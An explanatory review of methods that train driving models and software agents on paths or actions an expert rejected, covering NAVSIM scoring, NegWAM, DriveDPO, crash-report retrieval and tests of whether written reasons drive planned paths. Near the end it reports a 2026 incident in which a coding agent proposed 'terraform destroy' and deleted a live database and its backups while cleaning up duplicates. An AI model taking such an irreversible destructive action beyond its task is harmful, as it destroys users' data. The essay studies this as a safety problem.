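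Much of the conflict could come from differences between the studies rather than from two kinds of awareness. The Dutch learners practised each crash scenario early in their training, then had about 40 hours of lessons on the road before driving alone. The Australian novices had six weeks of training while already driving their own cars, and the researchers measured their driving straight afterwards. The Californian trial, unlike the Dutch study, was large enough to detect a moderate change in crashes.

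Those 40 hours of lessons may also matter. Kuipers and colleagues suspect that instructors teach learners to drive fluently, with higher speeds and shorter following distances than they had learned in the simulator. Learners whose instructors considered them ready after fewer lessons reported slightly more violations in their first year. Kuipers and colleagues therefore recommend teaching and rewarding larger safety margins throughout driver education. People who choose demonstrations for an imitation learner could make the same mistake if they select the smoothest drives without checking how much room the driver left.

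## Can a driving model be trained on the paths an expert rejected?

A log records one path through each scene, but a computer can propose other paths and check how each would have turned out. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use these checks to train driving models on bad paths as well as good ones. The models then score slightly higher on benchmarks, in one case mainly because they leave the road less often. But like ChauffeurNet, these methods cover only dangers in the recording, so they can't teach a model about the child who might be behind the parked van.

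Most of the methods look for negative examples that run close to the expert's path. A model trained on human driving already avoids absurd paths, such as a sharp turn into a hedge. A path that clips the kerb is more useful for training, because it looks so much like good driving that imitation alone barely discourages it.

Nobody knows whether the driver considered any of these paths. One program proposes them and another rejects them, so they are only a substitute for the expert's own rejected options. A takeover by a human supervisor comes closer to a recorded rejection. Zhang and colleagues describe a method, TakeAD, that learns preferences from recordings of takeovers.

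### How the evaluator scores a path

Much of this research uses NAVSIM, a benchmark that consists of recordings of real driving and a simple simulation. In the original version, which *NAVSIM* (2024) presents, a model receives sensor data and plans a path for the next four seconds. The simulation moves the car along this path while everyone else does exactly what they did in the recording. Version 2, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, gives the path a score of

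$$NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The four terms at the front are 1 if the car causes no collision ($NC$), stays on the drivable surface ($DAC$), drives in the right direction ($DDC$) and obeys traffic lights ($TLC$). A serious failure in any one makes the whole score zero. The fraction averages progress along the route ($EP$), time to collision ($TTC$), lane keeping ($LK$) and two comfort measures ($HC$ and $EC$). The original version has only $NC$ and $DAC$ at the front, and its fraction averages progress, time to collision and a single comfort measure with weights 5, 5 and 2. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

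A near miss therefore lowers the score much less than a crash does. A path that fails the time-to-collision check by passing too close to another car, but is otherwise perfect, still scores 11/16, or about 0.69.

Researchers report results on two sets of scenes, navtest and navhard. Navtest has about 12,000 scenes of mostly routine driving. Navhard has 450 difficult real scenes and 5,462 computer-generated follow-ups, in which the model has to continue from a slightly different position. The final navhard score multiplies the scores from these two stages, so a model that scores 0.7 on a real scene and 0.6 on its follow-ups gets 0.42.

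### How NegWAM finds its bad paths

NegWAM, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, starts from a world-action model, a network that predicts the coming camera images and the car's path together so that what it learns about how scenes develop can also help it plan. The model first learns from expert driving alone. It then trains for another 10,000 steps with near-expert negatives, and this second stage takes two hours on four graphics processors.

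The model's own mistakes would be an obvious source of negatives, but its plans hardly vary. When Zhang and colleagues generated eight plans for the same scene, the plans were on average only 2 centimetres apart. They therefore used an existing stock of about 16,000 paths. For each training scene, they measured how far each of these paths was from the expert's:

$$a = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=1}^{8}\lVert p_t - p_t^{+}\rVert$$

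Here $p_t$ is the car's position on the candidate path at moment $t$, and $p_t^{+}$ is the expert's position at the same moment. The eight moments are half a second apart.

As negatives, they kept the paths that scored zero and were between 0.3 and 1 metre from the expert's path. Any closer path would have left the model almost no room between the path to copy and the path to avoid. Half of the negatives are within 0.8 metres, and about 9% are within half a metre. Each time a scene comes up in training, the model receives up to 16 of that scene's negatives, chosen at random.

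Only paths that score zero count as negatives, so near misses are excluded and nearly every negative must involve a collision, leaving the road, driving the wrong way or running a red light.

### Pushing the model away from a bad path

The model keeps learning to copy the expert, but now also incurs a penalty for planning a path too close to a negative:

$$\ell = \max(0,\; 0.9\,a - d)$$

The negative's distance is $a$ from the expert's path and $d$ from the model's path. If the negative runs parallel to the expert's path, 0.8 metres to the left, the penalty starts when the model's path is within 0.72 metres of the negative.

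| Model's path | Distance from expert's path | Distance from negative | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the expert's | 0 m | 0.8 m | 0 |
| 0.3 m to the left | 0.3 m | 0.5 m | 0.22 |
| 0.3 m to the right | 0.3 m | 1.1 m | 0 |
| Same as the negative | 0.8 m | 0 m | 0.72 |

Ordinary imitation penalises the two 0.3-metre errors equally, but the new penalty applies only to the one that brings the car closer to the bad path.

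The factor of 0.9 keeps the penalty from ever applying to the expert's own path. *DriftParking* (2026), which uses near-expert negatives to teach automated parking, describes the problem this prevents. Its negatives stay at a fixed distance from the expert's path, so a constant push away from them would keep moving the model off that path even after it had learned to park correctly. DriftParking therefore weakens the push as the model improves.

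NegWAM also trains the model to judge whether a path fits a scene. An auxiliary branch of the network receives the current camera image with either the expert's path or one of the negatives, and gives each path a score. The loss for these scores is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^{+}/0.1}}{e^{s^{+}/0.1} + \sum_k e^{s_k^{-}/0.1}}$$

where $s^{+}$ is the score of the expert's path and $s_k^{-}$ is the score of negative $k$. With a single negative, the loss is 0.69 if both paths score the same, 0.31 if the expert's is ahead by 0.1, and 0.05 if it is ahead by 0.3. The branch shares most of its layers with the planner, so learning to rank the paths also changes how the model plans. Zhang and colleagues remove the branch after training, and the finished model takes almost exactly as long to plan as before.

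To illustrate what the branch had learned, they took one scene from each of three places and scored the paths from each scene in all three. Each path scored above zero in its own scene and below zero in the others. But a path from Boston may fit a street in Pittsburgh badly for many reasons other than danger, so this result doesn't show that the branch recognises danger.

### Fewer cars off the road, but no fewer collisions

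The table compares NegWAM with DriveWAM, the world-action model it started from, and with a version of DriveWAM that Zhang and colleagues trained using an earlier method, BeyondDrive.

| Model | navhard | navtest |
|---|---|---|
| DriveWAM | 37.7 | 92.2 |
| With BeyondDrive's negatives and loss | 38.8 | 92.9 |
| NegWAM | 40.4 | 93.3 |

The negatives account for about 2.2 of the 2.7 points gained on navhard, and the extra training accounts for the rest. Another 10,000 steps of ordinary imitation alone raised the score to 38.2. Adding only the repulsion penalty gave 39.1, and adding only the auxiliary branch gave 38.8.

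Even this may be slightly too high, because the published figure comes from the best of the settings that Zhang and colleagues compared on navhard itself. The benchmark has no separate scenes for choosing settings. Their six alternatives scored between 39.0 and 39.8, all above ordinary training. The navtest result also needs caution, because Cao and colleagues discourage reporting version 2 scores on navtest, which has no follow-up scenes.

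The individual parts of the score show that NegWAM was better than DriveWAM at staying on the road but not at avoiding collisions. On navhard's 450 real scenes, it stayed on the drivable surface in 94.4%, compared with 88.7% for DriveWAM, a difference of about 26 scenes. Its collision score was slightly lower than DriveWAM's on those scenes (96.6 compared with 96.8), on the follow-ups (79.2 compared with 79.5) and on navtest (98.1 compared with 98.4). A likely reason is that moving a path 0.8 metres sideways often takes the car over the edge of the road, while other vehicles tend to be further away. If so, most of the negatives would be examples of leaving the road rather than hitting another vehicle.

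NegWAM also scores far below the best planner on navhard. In March 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard listed a planner called DrivoR at 54.5. DrivoR proposes many paths and uses a learned scorer to pick one. Zhang and colleagues compared NegWAM mainly with models that have no such scorer.

They also tested NegWAM without further training in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets and lets the model drive through them continuously. Its main score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by an average of safety and comfort during the drive. *HUGSIM* (2024) describes easy scenarios in which other vehicles are absent or repeat their recorded movements, and harder ones that add vehicles that stop ahead, reverse or try to hit the car.

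| Difficulty | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 |

The whole improvement comes from the easy scenarios, and NegWAM did worse whenever the simulator added vehicles. The overall figures give the four levels equal weight, even though the public version of HUGSIM has only 80 easy scenarios out of 436, according to *PlanWAM* (2026). If every scenario counted equally, the overall gain would be about 2.3 points instead of 3.4.

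The results in individual scenes are also mixed, with NegWAM doing better than DriveWAM in some and worse in others. In one scene, someone opens the door of a parked vehicle, and NegWAM moves out to leave more room while DriveWAM passes close by. In another, the vehicle ahead has stopped. The expert overtakes it and DriveWAM slows down behind it, but NegWAM drives into it.

### Three other sources of bad paths

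BeyondDrive, which Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Imitation*, uses a neural network to generate bad paths near the expert's. Its sampling favours variety because the network might otherwise keep producing the same few failures. A planner called Latent TransFuser scored 89.7 on the original NAVSIM benchmark after this training, while other researchers list it at 83.8 without it. BeyondDrive helped the DriveWAM planner much less, adding 1.1 points, which was 0.6 more than ordinary extra training added. The two planners differ in many ways, so the bad paths may simply help a weaker planner more.

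Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, use the model's own plans. This works because their model chooses among 8,192 fixed paths and gives each a probability, so its plans vary more than those of Zhang and colleagues' model. In each scene, they draw 1,024 plans. The preferred one has the best combination of closeness to the human's path and evaluator score. The rejected one is the plan closest to the human's path among those that score below 0.3. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, a method from language models, with the loss

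$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)}\right]\right)$$

The preferred path is $w$, the rejected path is $l$, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model's current probability for a path is $\pi$, and a frozen reference copy's probability is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the model and the reference copy give the same probabilities, the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626.

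This raised the score on the original benchmark from 88.8 to 90.0. Shang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the rejected path is close to the human's. When they rejected the worst plan in each scene instead, the score reached only 89.3. Unlike NegWAM, DriveDPO improved the score for avoiding collisions, from 97.9 to 98.5.

The paths to avoid in *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) are mostly ones that human drivers took. The paper labels a recorded drive as negative if the car comes within two seconds of a collision during the next four seconds. This strict rule makes a third of the human driving negative, about 35,000 of NAVSIM's 103,000 training samples.

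For each negative, a program tries other speeds along the centre of the lane and keeps the path with the best evaluator score. The model, which can read and write text, receives the bad path with an explanation of what went wrong and learns to produce the better path. Reinforcement learning then rewards plans that are closer to the good path and further from the bad one. The score on the original benchmark rose from 87.8 to 89.1. Most of the change was in time to collision, the measure Tian and colleagues also used to label the data.

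They also trained and tested the model on DeepAccident, a set of simulated drives that includes 948 crashes. Its planned paths led to a collision in 3.36% of cases, compared with 5.13% for the best of the general-purpose models they tested.

| Method | Where the bad paths come from | What makes a path bad | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NegWAM | A fixed stock of paths | Evaluator score of zero | 37.7 to 40.4 (navhard) |
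| BeyondDrive | A network that generates them | Failing a safety filter | 83.8 to 89.7 (original benchmark) |
| DriveDPO | The model's own plans | Evaluator score below 0.3 | 88.8 to 90.0 (original benchmark) |
| SafeAlign-VLA | Recorded driving and simulated crashes | Coming within two seconds of a collision | 87.8 to 89.1 (original benchmark) |

The navhard scores use a different scale from the others. The 83.8 for BeyondDrive's planner comes from a separate publication, so that comparison is less exact.

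### Passing the van at full speed

Suppose the training data included the drive past the parked van, and the evaluator had to score holding 30 mph. The evaluator would move the car past the van while replaying the recorded traffic. Nobody steps out in the recording, so the car would hit no one, stay on the road and pass every check.

Holding 30 mph might even score higher than what the driver did. In the first four seconds of the log, the faster car covers about 54 metres and the driver about 47. If the evaluator measured progress against the faster car, the driver would get 0.88 for progress and 0.95 overall under the original formula, while the faster car would get 1. The human drives in the original benchmark lose points in the same way. They average 94.8, and almost all of the missing points are for progress.

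NegWAM's search would leave out this option. Its distance measure compares positions at the same moment, and the faster car gradually pulls ahead, so the two paths are on average about 2.7 metres apart, beyond the search limit of 1 metre. This limit makes sense for finding small steering errors, but it excludes many decisions about speed, which matter most beside the van.

The other methods have much the same gap. DriveDPO rejects only paths that score below 0.3. It would probably still rank the driver's path above the faster one, but only because the driver chose it. BeyondDrive can generate new paths, but if its filter compares them with recorded traffic, it wouldn't reject 30 mph either. SafeAlign-VLA would use a careless driver who passed the van at 30 mph as a positive example, because no collision was close.

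A method that also looks for good alternatives could make matters worse. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) smoothly stretches and shifts each recorded path, which can change the car's speed as well as its position. Alternatives that score at least 0.95 and pass some further checks become extra paths for the model to copy, 2.61 million in all from about 96,000 scenes. Holding 30 mph past the van could be one of them, and the model would then learn to do what the careful driver avoided. The paper's best model scores 95.6 on the original benchmark, above the human drivers' 94.8. This doesn't show that it drives more safely than they do, since a model can gain points by giving up a safety margin that turned out to be unnecessary.

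Making the simulated traffic react to the car would not solve this. In version 2 of NAVSIM, other vehicles can brake for the car, but pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. Reactive traffic also doesn't add pedestrians who were absent from the recording. In *SimScale* (2025), which generates extra training scenes, replacing replayed traffic with reactive traffic raised navhard scores by only 0.7 to 1.1 points.

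These methods can still capture some dangers that caused no harm. Time to collision is an estimate of how long two road users would take to hit each other if they carried on as they were, so it can be used to identify near misses. Many of SafeAlign-VLA's 35,000 negatives are probably of this kind. The danger has to appear in the recording, so a cyclist who swerved away in time would count, but a child whom nobody saw would not.

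A good benchmark score would not reveal the gap either. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced DrivoR's view of the current scene with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The modified planner had the car's speed and the road layout, but no information about the traffic around it. It still scored 91.1 on the original benchmark, compared with 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras. On navhard it scored 45.0, higher than NegWAM. Löwens and colleagues found that it drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and that its starting speed often indicated that the human driver was already braking.

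The results were very different in RealEngine, a simulator that can add road users who weren't in the recording. With road users added, the planner without cameras scored 28.1. DrivoR with cameras scored 53.8, down from 88.2 in RealEngine's ordinary scenes.

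## Do written reasons and crash reports teach a driving model what to avoid?

Unlike a recorded path, a written account can describe a danger that never materialised. Researchers have therefore given driving models crash reports to consult and written reasons to learn from. These help on some tests, but there is little evidence so far that training on written reasons prevents collisions. Most reasons cover only dangers that the driver visibly responded to or that a program could measure in the scene. Models also often plan much the same path when somebody changes the reason.

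### Looking up similar crashes

Crash reports describe how ordinary driving went wrong, but they look nothing like driving logs. The American reports label the cars "V1" and "V2", use compass directions and don't describe the view from the driver's seat. Patrikar and colleagues used a language model to rewrite about 1,400 of them, each from one driver's viewpoint. They then described ordinary drives from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, in the same form, with separate short descriptions of the road, the car, its action and the other road users.

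To check a proposed action, such as holding speed past a van, the system compares each of these descriptions with its counterpart in every stored entry and adds up the similarities. It then passes the most similar entries to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that processes images and text. GPT-4o labels the action unsafe, safe or reasonable, where "safe" again means harmless but not what a reasonable driver would choose.

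People had labelled 1,275 scene-action pairs, 425 for each of the three answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o agreed with them.

| What GPT-4o received | Reasonable actions recognised | Unsafe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| The scene only | 24% | 72% |
| The scene and similar ordinary drives | 27% | 68% |
| The scene, similar ordinary drives and similar crashes | 53% | 50% |

Reading about crashes made the model less cautious. It called 37% of reasonable actions unsafe when given the scene alone and 41% when given ordinary drives. Patrikar and colleagues think real crashes showed the model the limits of acceptable driving, so it stopped treating every assertive move as dangerous.

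But with the crash reports it also missed half of the unsafe actions and rated 36% of them reasonable. Many of the mistakes happened when none of the retrieved reports closely matched the scene. Patrikar and colleagues suggest that the model treated the lack of a matching crash as weak evidence of safety. With only 1,400 reports, many kinds of crash will have no good match. They expect a larger collection to help, and propose prompting the model to work through what could go wrong whenever no report matches closely, but they tested neither idea.

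With the crash reports, the model's recognition of reasonable actions rose by 29 percentage points, while its recognition of unsafe ones fell by 22. The reports may therefore have changed the model's threshold for calling an action unsafe more than its ability to detect danger.

In a fourth configuration, the model proposed other actions the car could take and looked up precedents for each before judging the original one. It still recognised 53% of reasonable actions, and it made the most dangerous kind of error, calling an unsafe action reasonable, in 24% of unsafe cases, down from 36% with the simpler lookup. However, GPT-4o recognised 72% of unsafe actions from the scene alone, so it called at most 28% of them reasonable, and the full system improved on that by at most 4 percentage points.

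All of this tests judgement at the moment of decision. Patrikar and colleagues did not train a driving model on the reports, and they warn that their system may be too slow to use in a moving car. They think it could be used sooner to check driving policies offline.

### Remembering which actions failed

A system can also store the outcomes of actions the driver didn't take. In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) let a language model drive on a simulated highway. After each risky drive, they return to a critical moment and try every available action, such as slowing down or changing lane, under four versions of the surrounding traffic. They store the moment only if at least one action leaves a way to avoid a collision in all four versions and at least one other leaves no way to avoid one in two or more. On later drives, the model first makes its own decision, then reconsiders only if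 it differs from the action recommended for the most similar stored moment.

In the densest traffic tested, the model finished 83.3% of drives without a collision, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. In a separate comparison, it finished 66.7% when its memory held only the last few moments of traffic. Checking the alternatives in simulation mattered less, since the driving model still finished 78.9% when the language model analyzed what had gone wrong without testing other actions. If each version drove 90 times, as in the main experiment, that is 71 successes instead of 75, a difference that could easily be chance.

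After a crash, the system stores the last moment when the car could still have avoided it. Like a supervisor's late takeover, this teaches escape more than early caution. The four versions of the traffic also differ only in how vehicles already on the road move.

### Reasons written after the drive

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents an NVIDIA driving model that writes a short reason before it plans a path. A typical reason is that the car is moving right because a stopped truck blocks the left of the lane. The model learned to do this from 700,000 video clips with written reasons. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the reasons, and people wrote or checked roughly a tenth, all without asking the drivers.

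The labeller first watches the two seconds before a decision and lists what might matter. The labeller then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and writes a sentence that connects the two. This order keeps the reason from citing events that the driver couldn't yet have known about. The reason can still be wrong, because the labeller, like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, is looking for a plausible cause of an action that has already happened.

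The rules discourage labellers from mentioning most dangers that never materialised. A reason may include only factors that directly influenced the decision, and *Alpamayo-R1* criticises earlier datasets for vague advice to be cautious. Labellers can still note that another car might cut in, and one category of clips covers pedestrians who seem about to cross but wait. For the parked van, a good label under these rules might be "move right to leave room for the parked van". The labeller would not have to add that a child could be behind it, or that holding 30 mph would be dangerous.

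NVIDIA tested the model in closed loop in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, and compared it with a model trained on the same clips without the reasons.

| Measure | Trained on paths only | Trained on paths and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Average distance between such events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |

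The model with reasons left the road less often, but the difference in close encounters was only about one scenario. NegWAM's near-expert negatives had a similar effect. Other road users also repeated their recorded movements, so this test, like NAVSIM, doesn't measure whether a model allows for people who might appear.

Part of the benefit of training on written reasons may come from naming the manoeuvre rather than explaining it. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six paths planned by the comparison model was on average 0.99 metres from the human driver's path. Training on simple descriptions of the car's movements, such as "steer left", cut this to 0.93 metres, and training on reasons cut it to 0.87.

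In a later stage of training, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, and the largest safety gain came from penalising unsafe paths directly, which didn't involve language. Rewarding good reasons and paths that matched them reduced close encounters in the planned paths from 6.9% to 6.2%. Adding the penalty reduced the rate to 3.7%.

### Nine ways to change speed

A program can write reasons that explicitly cover rejected options. In *C-CoT*, Tian, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on 2,496 samples from DeepAccident, the set of simulated drives that SafeAlign-VLA also used. DeepAccident's crashes reconstruct situations from American crash reports. The model describes the scene, picks out the most threatening road user, judges the current risk, considers what would happen if the car acted differently, and then plans a path.

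For the fourth of these steps, a program checks nine speed plans. In each, the car accelerates, holds its speed or slows down for the first second, then does any one of the three for the next two seconds. The program marks a plan as unsafe if it would bring the car within three seconds of hitting another vehicle. The model therefore learns statements like "holding speed would be unsafe, and slowing down would be safe", even from scenes where nobody crashed.

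This is closer than anything in NVIDIA's labels to the information missing from the log of the van. But the program considers only other vehicles when it measures danger, so it would still miss a child who might be behind the van.

The counterfactual step also helped only a little. The table compares the full model with versions that Tian and colleagues made by removing some of the steps.

| Version | Planned paths that collided | Unsafe scenes recognised |
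|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.52% | 81.9% |
| No counterfactual step | 3.69% | 78.0% |
| No written reasoning at all | 4.72% | not applicable |

Tian and colleagues tested on about 500 samples. If each sample counts once, removing the counterfactual step added roughly one collision, and removing all the reasoning added about six. Either difference could be due to chance. They describe the reduced versions as variants of the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether any of them learned from actions alone. They also checked only planned paths, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would be safer driving in closed loop.

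### Adding hazards to real scenes

Recorded drives rarely contain the dangers these methods are supposed to teach. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds them by using an image editor to insert hazards into camera images from nuScenes, leaving the rest of each scene unchanged. It defines 21 tasks in six groups: people or objects that suddenly emerge, blocked lanes, narrow gaps, conflicts over signals and rules, conflicts at intersections, and damaged road surfaces. The benchmark has 3,181 edited scenes. Luo and colleagues inspected 168 by hand and accepted 163.

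The human's original path may now run straight through the hazard, so it is no use as a model answer. Luo and colleagues instead mark out the dangerous area and measure how far the planned path stays from it:

$$\text{HCC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-u_i)\,\min\!\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{\text{safe}}},\,1\right)$$

In scene $i$ of $N$, $u_i$ is 1 if the car would enter the dangerous area and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the closest the car would come to it, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required clearance. A path through the dangerous area scores 0. If $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 metre, a path that passes 0.4 metres away scores 0.4, and a path that passes 2 metres away scores 1.

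None of the seven planners tested did well. The best, ST-P3, entered the dangerous area in 78.1% of scenes and had a clearance score of 21.0%. It dates from 2022 and doesn't use language, yet it did slightly better than newer planners built on language models. DrivoR came last despite its high navhard score, entering the dangerous area in 92.1% of scenes and scoring 4.9% for clearance.

These failures may have several causes. The planners received the same speed and driving history as in the original scene, so one that mostly continues the car's recent motion would drive straight into the hazard. The edited images may also have contributed, and Luo and colleagues checked a single planned path per scene rather than a continuous drive. Still, the inserted hazards are visible, and a planner that drives through a visible pedestrian is unlikely to slow down for one who might be hidden.

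Luo and colleagues also tested whether a written record of the risk would help. One vision-language model takes the scene and the list of hazard types and generates a record of whether there is a hazard, what kind it is and what the car should do about it. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL, then selects one of five strategies, such as stopping or yielding. With the record, it selected an acceptable strategy in 70.7% of cases, up from 51.9% without it. Its choice was not cautious enough in 29.2% of hazardous cases, down from 45.5%.

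This is a large improvement, but the record includes a recommended strategy, so the second model may just have followed it. The record's author also had a list of the benchmark's hazards, which the second model lacked when working alone. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the records led to needless caution in harmless scenes. The second model only chose strategies and did not plan a path or drive.

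### Does the car act on its stated reason?

A model can learn to write good reasons and plan good paths without using one to produce the other. Alpamayo-R1's training on reasons used the behaviour-cloning loss with text added. For one clip, with scene $s$, written reason $r$ and driven path $a$, the loss is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid s) = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s, r)$$

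The first term on the right falls as the model gets better at writing the labeller's reason, and the second falls as it gets better at planning the driver's path. The model can use the scene for both, so if the camera images are enough to predict the path, it can ignore the reason when planning and still reach a low loss. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that such text may explain an action after the fact, and recommends changing the text to see whether the action changes.

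Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They let each model write its reason, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version. In one edit, "nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" became "nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". Even a paraphrase can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted that shift. The table shows how far the path moved on average, in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras in the last column.

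| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on whether there was any text than on its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, responded most consistently to the meaning, perhaps because it was trained with reinforcement learning and the tested version of Alpamayo-R1 was not. But its largest response was only about a fifth as large as the effect of blanking the cameras.

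A small response can be reasonable. If the cameras show a truck on the right and the edited text puts it on the left, a good driver would trust the cameras. Still, the result means that a reader learns less about why the car moved from the stated reason than they might think.

Manalu and colleagues also compared the unedited reasons with the paths. When Alpamayo-1.5's written reason included a move left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. For Alpamayo-R1, the count was 59 of 121. The end of the path is a rough measure, since a car that moves out around an obstacle may be back in its lane by then. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but changing the stated decision hardly changed the path, so agreement between the two doesn't prove that the reason caused the action.

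NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to try to connect Alpamayo-R1's written reasons with the path it plans. When training rewarded only the quality of the reasons, their score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the planned path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Also rewarding agreement raised it to 0.85. The agreement reward compares the stated manoeuvre with the planned one, so a model could earn it by describing a path it would have planned anyway.

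Other studies also suggest that written reasons have little effect on the path a model plans. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites an experiment in which small changes to the camera images made Alpamayo-R1 plan different paths, some ending in collisions, while its stated reasons stayed the same. Manalu and colleagues describe work by Song and others, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning and concluded that the reasoning was a "byproduct rather than a causal mediator" of planning. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its path did not change. Manalu and colleagues' averages over many scenes are better evidence, and they suggest a weak influence rather than none.

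### A parked van that counts as irrelevant

Driving models may also fail to recognise latent hazards. Chembu and colleagues wrote 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes and sorted the visible objects into three kinds. Active objects affect what the car is doing now. Dormant objects don't affect it yet but could within half a second, like a pedestrian who might step off the kerb. Distractors have no plausible effect on the car.

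The 13 models Chembu and colleagues tested correctly answered an average of 55.7% of the questions about active objects and 48.5% of those about dormant ones. Alpamayo-1.5 got 30.7% of the dormant questions right, compared with 70.2% for Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model with the same language backbone. Some of the difference may come from counting answers in the wrong format as errors. They attribute much of the loss to training that rewards a model's reasoning together with familiar driving paths.

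Models that answered more questions correctly did not plan noticeably better paths. The correlation between question accuracy and path error was −0.1, whereas a strong benefit would have brought it close to −1. But with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

The benchmark also has a gap, because it counts an object as dormant only if the object's own actions could affect the car. A parked van qualifies if it might pull out, but not because someone might be behind it. A white van is one of the distractors in the scene that Chembu and colleagues use to explain their labels. A model that named such a van as a reason to slow down, because it could hide a child, would lose marks.

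## How can software agents learn from actions the expert did not take?

A software agent can often try a risky command in a copy of the system it works on, whereas a driver can't safely pass a van at 30 mph just to see what happens. Researchers have used such copies to train agents on actions the expert did not take, and these agents complete more tasks than agents that only imitate. It is less clear whether they avoid more disasters, because the training mostly covers the immediate effects of an action.

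A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer. The model receives a task in words, writes a command, receives the result as text, and continues until the task seems finished. The state is everything the model has received so far, and the action is what it writes next. Developers often train agents by behaviour cloning on records of completed tasks, which they call supervised fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the loss should cover only what the agent wrote, not the computer's replies.

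### A clean-up that deleted a live database

In February 2026, an agent deleted a database that held two and a half years of students' work on a website for online courses. The site's owner, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

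While the agent worked, Grigorev copied his old files to the new computer. The agent unpacked them, and the old state file, which listed the live website, replaced the current one. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the state file, as a simpler option than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought that was logical and let it run. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the site, found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

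With the earlier state file, the same command would probably have removed only the duplicates. It became dangerous because a file had changed and Grigorev hadn't noticed.

A careful engineer doing the same clean-up might have opened the state file, seen the live database in it, and carried on deleting the duplicates one by one. The record would show that the engineer read a file and then made a series of small deletions. Agent records contain some checks that a driving log lacks, because a check is often a command. But this record wouldn't include `terraform destroy` or the engineer's reason for choosing the slower method, so a learner could treat reading the file as a wasted step.

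*FailForge* (2026) notes that most training pipelines also filter the records, keeping only runs that pass an automatic check. This removes many mistakes, but it can also remove good refusals. If an engineer stops halfway to ask whether anyone still uses a database, the run may fail the check because the task is unfinished.

### Trying the actions the expert passed over

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, start from expert demonstrations. At each state, the model they are about to train proposes several alternatives to the expert's action. A program carries out each alternative in the environment and saves the next state, which might be an error message or a new web page. Nobody scores the results. Zhang and colleagues turn these results into training data in two ways.

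In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict what each action leads to. The loss is

$$L_{\text{IWM}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(s_i^j \mid s_i, a_i^j)$$

Here $s_i$ is a state from the demonstrations, $a_i^j$ is the $j$-th alternative action, and $s_i^j$ is the state that followed it. The training also includes the expert's own actions and their results. Afterwards, the same model learns to copy the expert by ordinary behaviour cloning.

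In self-reflection, the model receives the expert's action, the alternatives and all the results, and writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better. It then trains on producing both the explanation and the action:

$$L_{\text{SR}} = -\sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(c_i^j, a_i \mid s_i)$$

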